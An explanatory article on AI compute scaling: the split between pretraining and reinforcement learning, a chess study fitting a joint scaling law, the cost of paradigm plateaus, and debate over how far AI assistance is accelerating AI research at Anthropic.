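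Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or to spend as much on training GPT-5 as it had on GPT-4.5. Post-training at a larger scale requires many experiments and a lot of good training data, and a larger model takes longer to produce each rollout. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

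A shortage of chips pushed in the same direction. Another hundredfold step in the GPT series would have required a pretraining run of about 10^27 FLOPs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Josh You called devoting that many GPUs to one run "pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOPs before 2027.

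The same article quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote that pretraining was not dead but "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". He seems to have meant that reasoning was still gaining more than a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The worked example shows that scaling reasoning first would have made sense even if both paradigms had log-linear returns, provided reasoning started from a much smaller base.

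McGrew's account and Epoch AI's both imply that developers would return to pretraining once RL became expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check the forecast directly because OpenAI hasn't published the figure, but the steep fall in OpenAI's loss from early 2026 is what one would expect if the forecast was right. That fall is also the main reason to prefer their explanation of the 2025 pause to the view that pretraining had reached its limit.

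A good split of compute doesn't guarantee a better model, though. xAI's Grok 4 was very large and used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which would be the ideal split in the worked example. But according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect xAI put less work into its methods than its competitors did.

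### A scaling law for pretraining and RL together

The worked example treats the two stages as independent, but a better base model may also make RL more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with chess. Even a small model can learn to play, and every puzzle has a known solution, so the team could vary both stages many times.

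The team first pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out reasoning consisting of several possible continuations of the game followed by the best one. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if all its moves in a puzzle were correct. For four of the model sizes, they started RL from base models at different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations.

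Most of the RL runs were too short to reach the upper bend of the sigmoid, so the team fitted a straight line to each. They found that they could predict the height and slope of these lines from the pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the pass rate on medium-difficulty puzzles, C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10^20 FLOPs. The pass rate at C_ref is f, which depends on the pretraining loss L. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g, which rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

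The loss predicted performance better after a lot of RL than after a little. Its rank correlation with the pass rate (1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher pass rate) rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of RL to 0.99 at 10^20.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak base model scores 40% at the reference amount of RL compute and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a strong one scores 50% and gains 6. With a hundredth of that compute, they score 32% and 38%. The strong model's lead grows from 6 points to 10 as RL compute increases to the reference amount. A developer who compares the base models after a short RL run will underestimate how much the additional pretraining improves scores after a longer one.

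To find the best split, Shen and colleagues combined this law with a Chinchilla law for chess and calculated the results of many hypothetical training runs. The best share of total compute for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. In actual runs with a 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Starting RL early from a poorly trained base model was not worthwhile.

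In the worked example, the best RL share of compute is the same at every budget. In chess it rises with the budget, because each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, while each tenfold increase in RL compute adds at least as much as the one before. The chess share of 20% to 28% is close to the quarter implied by Ord's slope, but this is probably a coincidence, since Ord's figures come from testing models thousands of times larger on mathematics.

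The best split also depends on what the developer wants, and these shares are for pass@1. RL barely improved the larger models' pass@16, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The way RL changed the models' move preferences may explain this. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move whose probability had been below 5%, but it also strengthened the model's preference for wrong moves.

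The team also tested the pattern outside chess, using a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They gave the same fine-tuning and RL to 14 versions of the model, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. A lower loss predicted better results after RL, and longer pretraining went with a steeper slope. This is good evidence that the two stages reinforce each other in language models too. But all 14 versions had the same number of parameters, and the team did not work out the best split for mathematics, so the 20% to 28% range comes from chess alone.

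There are several reasons not to apply those percentages to a frontier model. The largest hypothetical budget was 10^21 FLOPs, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest real ones. Chess needs no knowledge of the world, and the vocabulary used here had only 81 tokens. The law has no ceiling for RL, so a developer can't use it to tell when a recipe is exhausted and it's time to stop. The law also measures compute in FLOPs, and a FLOP can take more GPU time in one stage than in another.

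Even the claim that RL's share should keep rising is disputed. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, the best share for RL first rises with the budget, then falls. That model also lets the developer put more compute into supervised fine-tuning, which is the most efficient option when the worked examples contain no errors. For a given base model, a larger post-training budget shifts the best split towards fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout, so their law could not have shown such a shift. In both studies, pretraining gets the largest share, and better pretraining makes RL more worthwhile.

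### What a plateau in one paradigm costs the field

If one paradigm stops improving, developers can put all their additional compute into another, but the same progress then takes more compute. The next table continues the worked example, starting from 100 units in each paradigm, under the assumption that pretraining beyond 100 units adds nothing.

| Score | Total compute if both paradigms work | Total compute if pretraining stops at 100 units |
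|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 632 | 1,100 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 7 | 6,325 | 100,100 |

Each further point takes 3.2 times as much compute as the last with both paradigms, but soon takes ten times as much with RL alone. The first point after the plateau takes less than twice the compute it would have taken with both, which a company with a growing budget might hardly notice, but the third takes 16 times as much. A third paradigm that worked as well as the other two would lower the increase per point from 3.2 times to about 2.2.

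Successive S-curves can sustain a steady trend. Each method's gains eventually flatten, but if developers move to a new method before that happens, the total keeps rising. Suppose each paradigm adds 20 points to a capability index before it is exhausted. If a new paradigm arrives every 18 months, the index rises by an average of about 13 points a year. If one arrives every three years, the average drops to about 7, even though each paradigm still adds 20 points.

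METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence for this view. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the trend steepened during 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow down again by 2027 at the latest, when RL accounts for much of the compute that developers spend on training. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, still tenfold a year.

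But the trend doesn't explain where the next curve will come from, and there are few past examples to extrapolate from. Developers moved towards RL in late 2024. When OpenAI's loss began to fall again in 2026, the company was returning to a paradigm it had never exhausted, so this is evidence that old curves can last longer than expected, not that new ones keep arriving. In the debate that Patel hosted in September, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said that much depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the distance is small, there may be few curves left to find.

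The field may not need a new paradigm soon. Changes to the RL recipe have raised the performance it can reach, and better pretraining increases the gains from RL. But both kinds of improvement require research, so how long the current paradigm lasts depends on whether research can produce them fast enough.

### Whether each new curve costs more

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that ideas become harder to find as research goes on, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He disputes the theory that AI will improve itself faster and faster without limit. He estimates that the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

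In a simplified picture of the loop, every 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 10% · k, which in turn brings 10% · k², and so on. The total is 10% / (1 − k) if k is less than 1, but the improvements never die out if k is 1 or more. On Naam's estimate, k would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would make progress 11% to 25% faster than without it. METR (2026) introduces more careful models of this kind in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote.

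Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The strongest reply was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and internal models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is now roughly twice as fast. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

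If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. In the simplified picture, k would then be 0.44, well above Naam's range but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. But METR's estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. If AI's share is still 80%, k could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.60 across that range. The calculation also assumes that the change of pace lasts, so k is lower if much of Anthropic's gain was a single jump.

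Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and research compute would double the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Once the additional research compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would put k below 0.33 in the simplified picture. This objection concerns research compute, whereas the one METR rejected was about the compute used to train models. It also supports part of Naam's case, because much of Anthropic's faster progress would then have come from more hardware.

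Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts that ideas get harder to find and draws a more dramatic conclusion from it. Overall progress is the product of more training compute and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps two- to threefold. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old trend, researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much done, which is the square of the speedup in methods.

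Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. Employees informally report about twelve times as much. Their reports are consistent with Cotra's guess, but they are weak evidence because people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

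Cotra's calculation implies that even doubling the pace takes an enormous amount of AI labour, as someone who believes in steep diminishing returns would expect. But AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, since each new model is more capable and companies can run many copies. In the simplified picture, k would then rise as AI took over more of the research. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

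How far it compounds depends on whether something else holds research back. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks redacted. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, described one possible bottleneck in the September debate. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because progress is then limited by whatever the model does badly, such as judging which results to trust. Each new model removes some of these weaknesses, but Schulman finds it hard to predict how many more rounds that will take.
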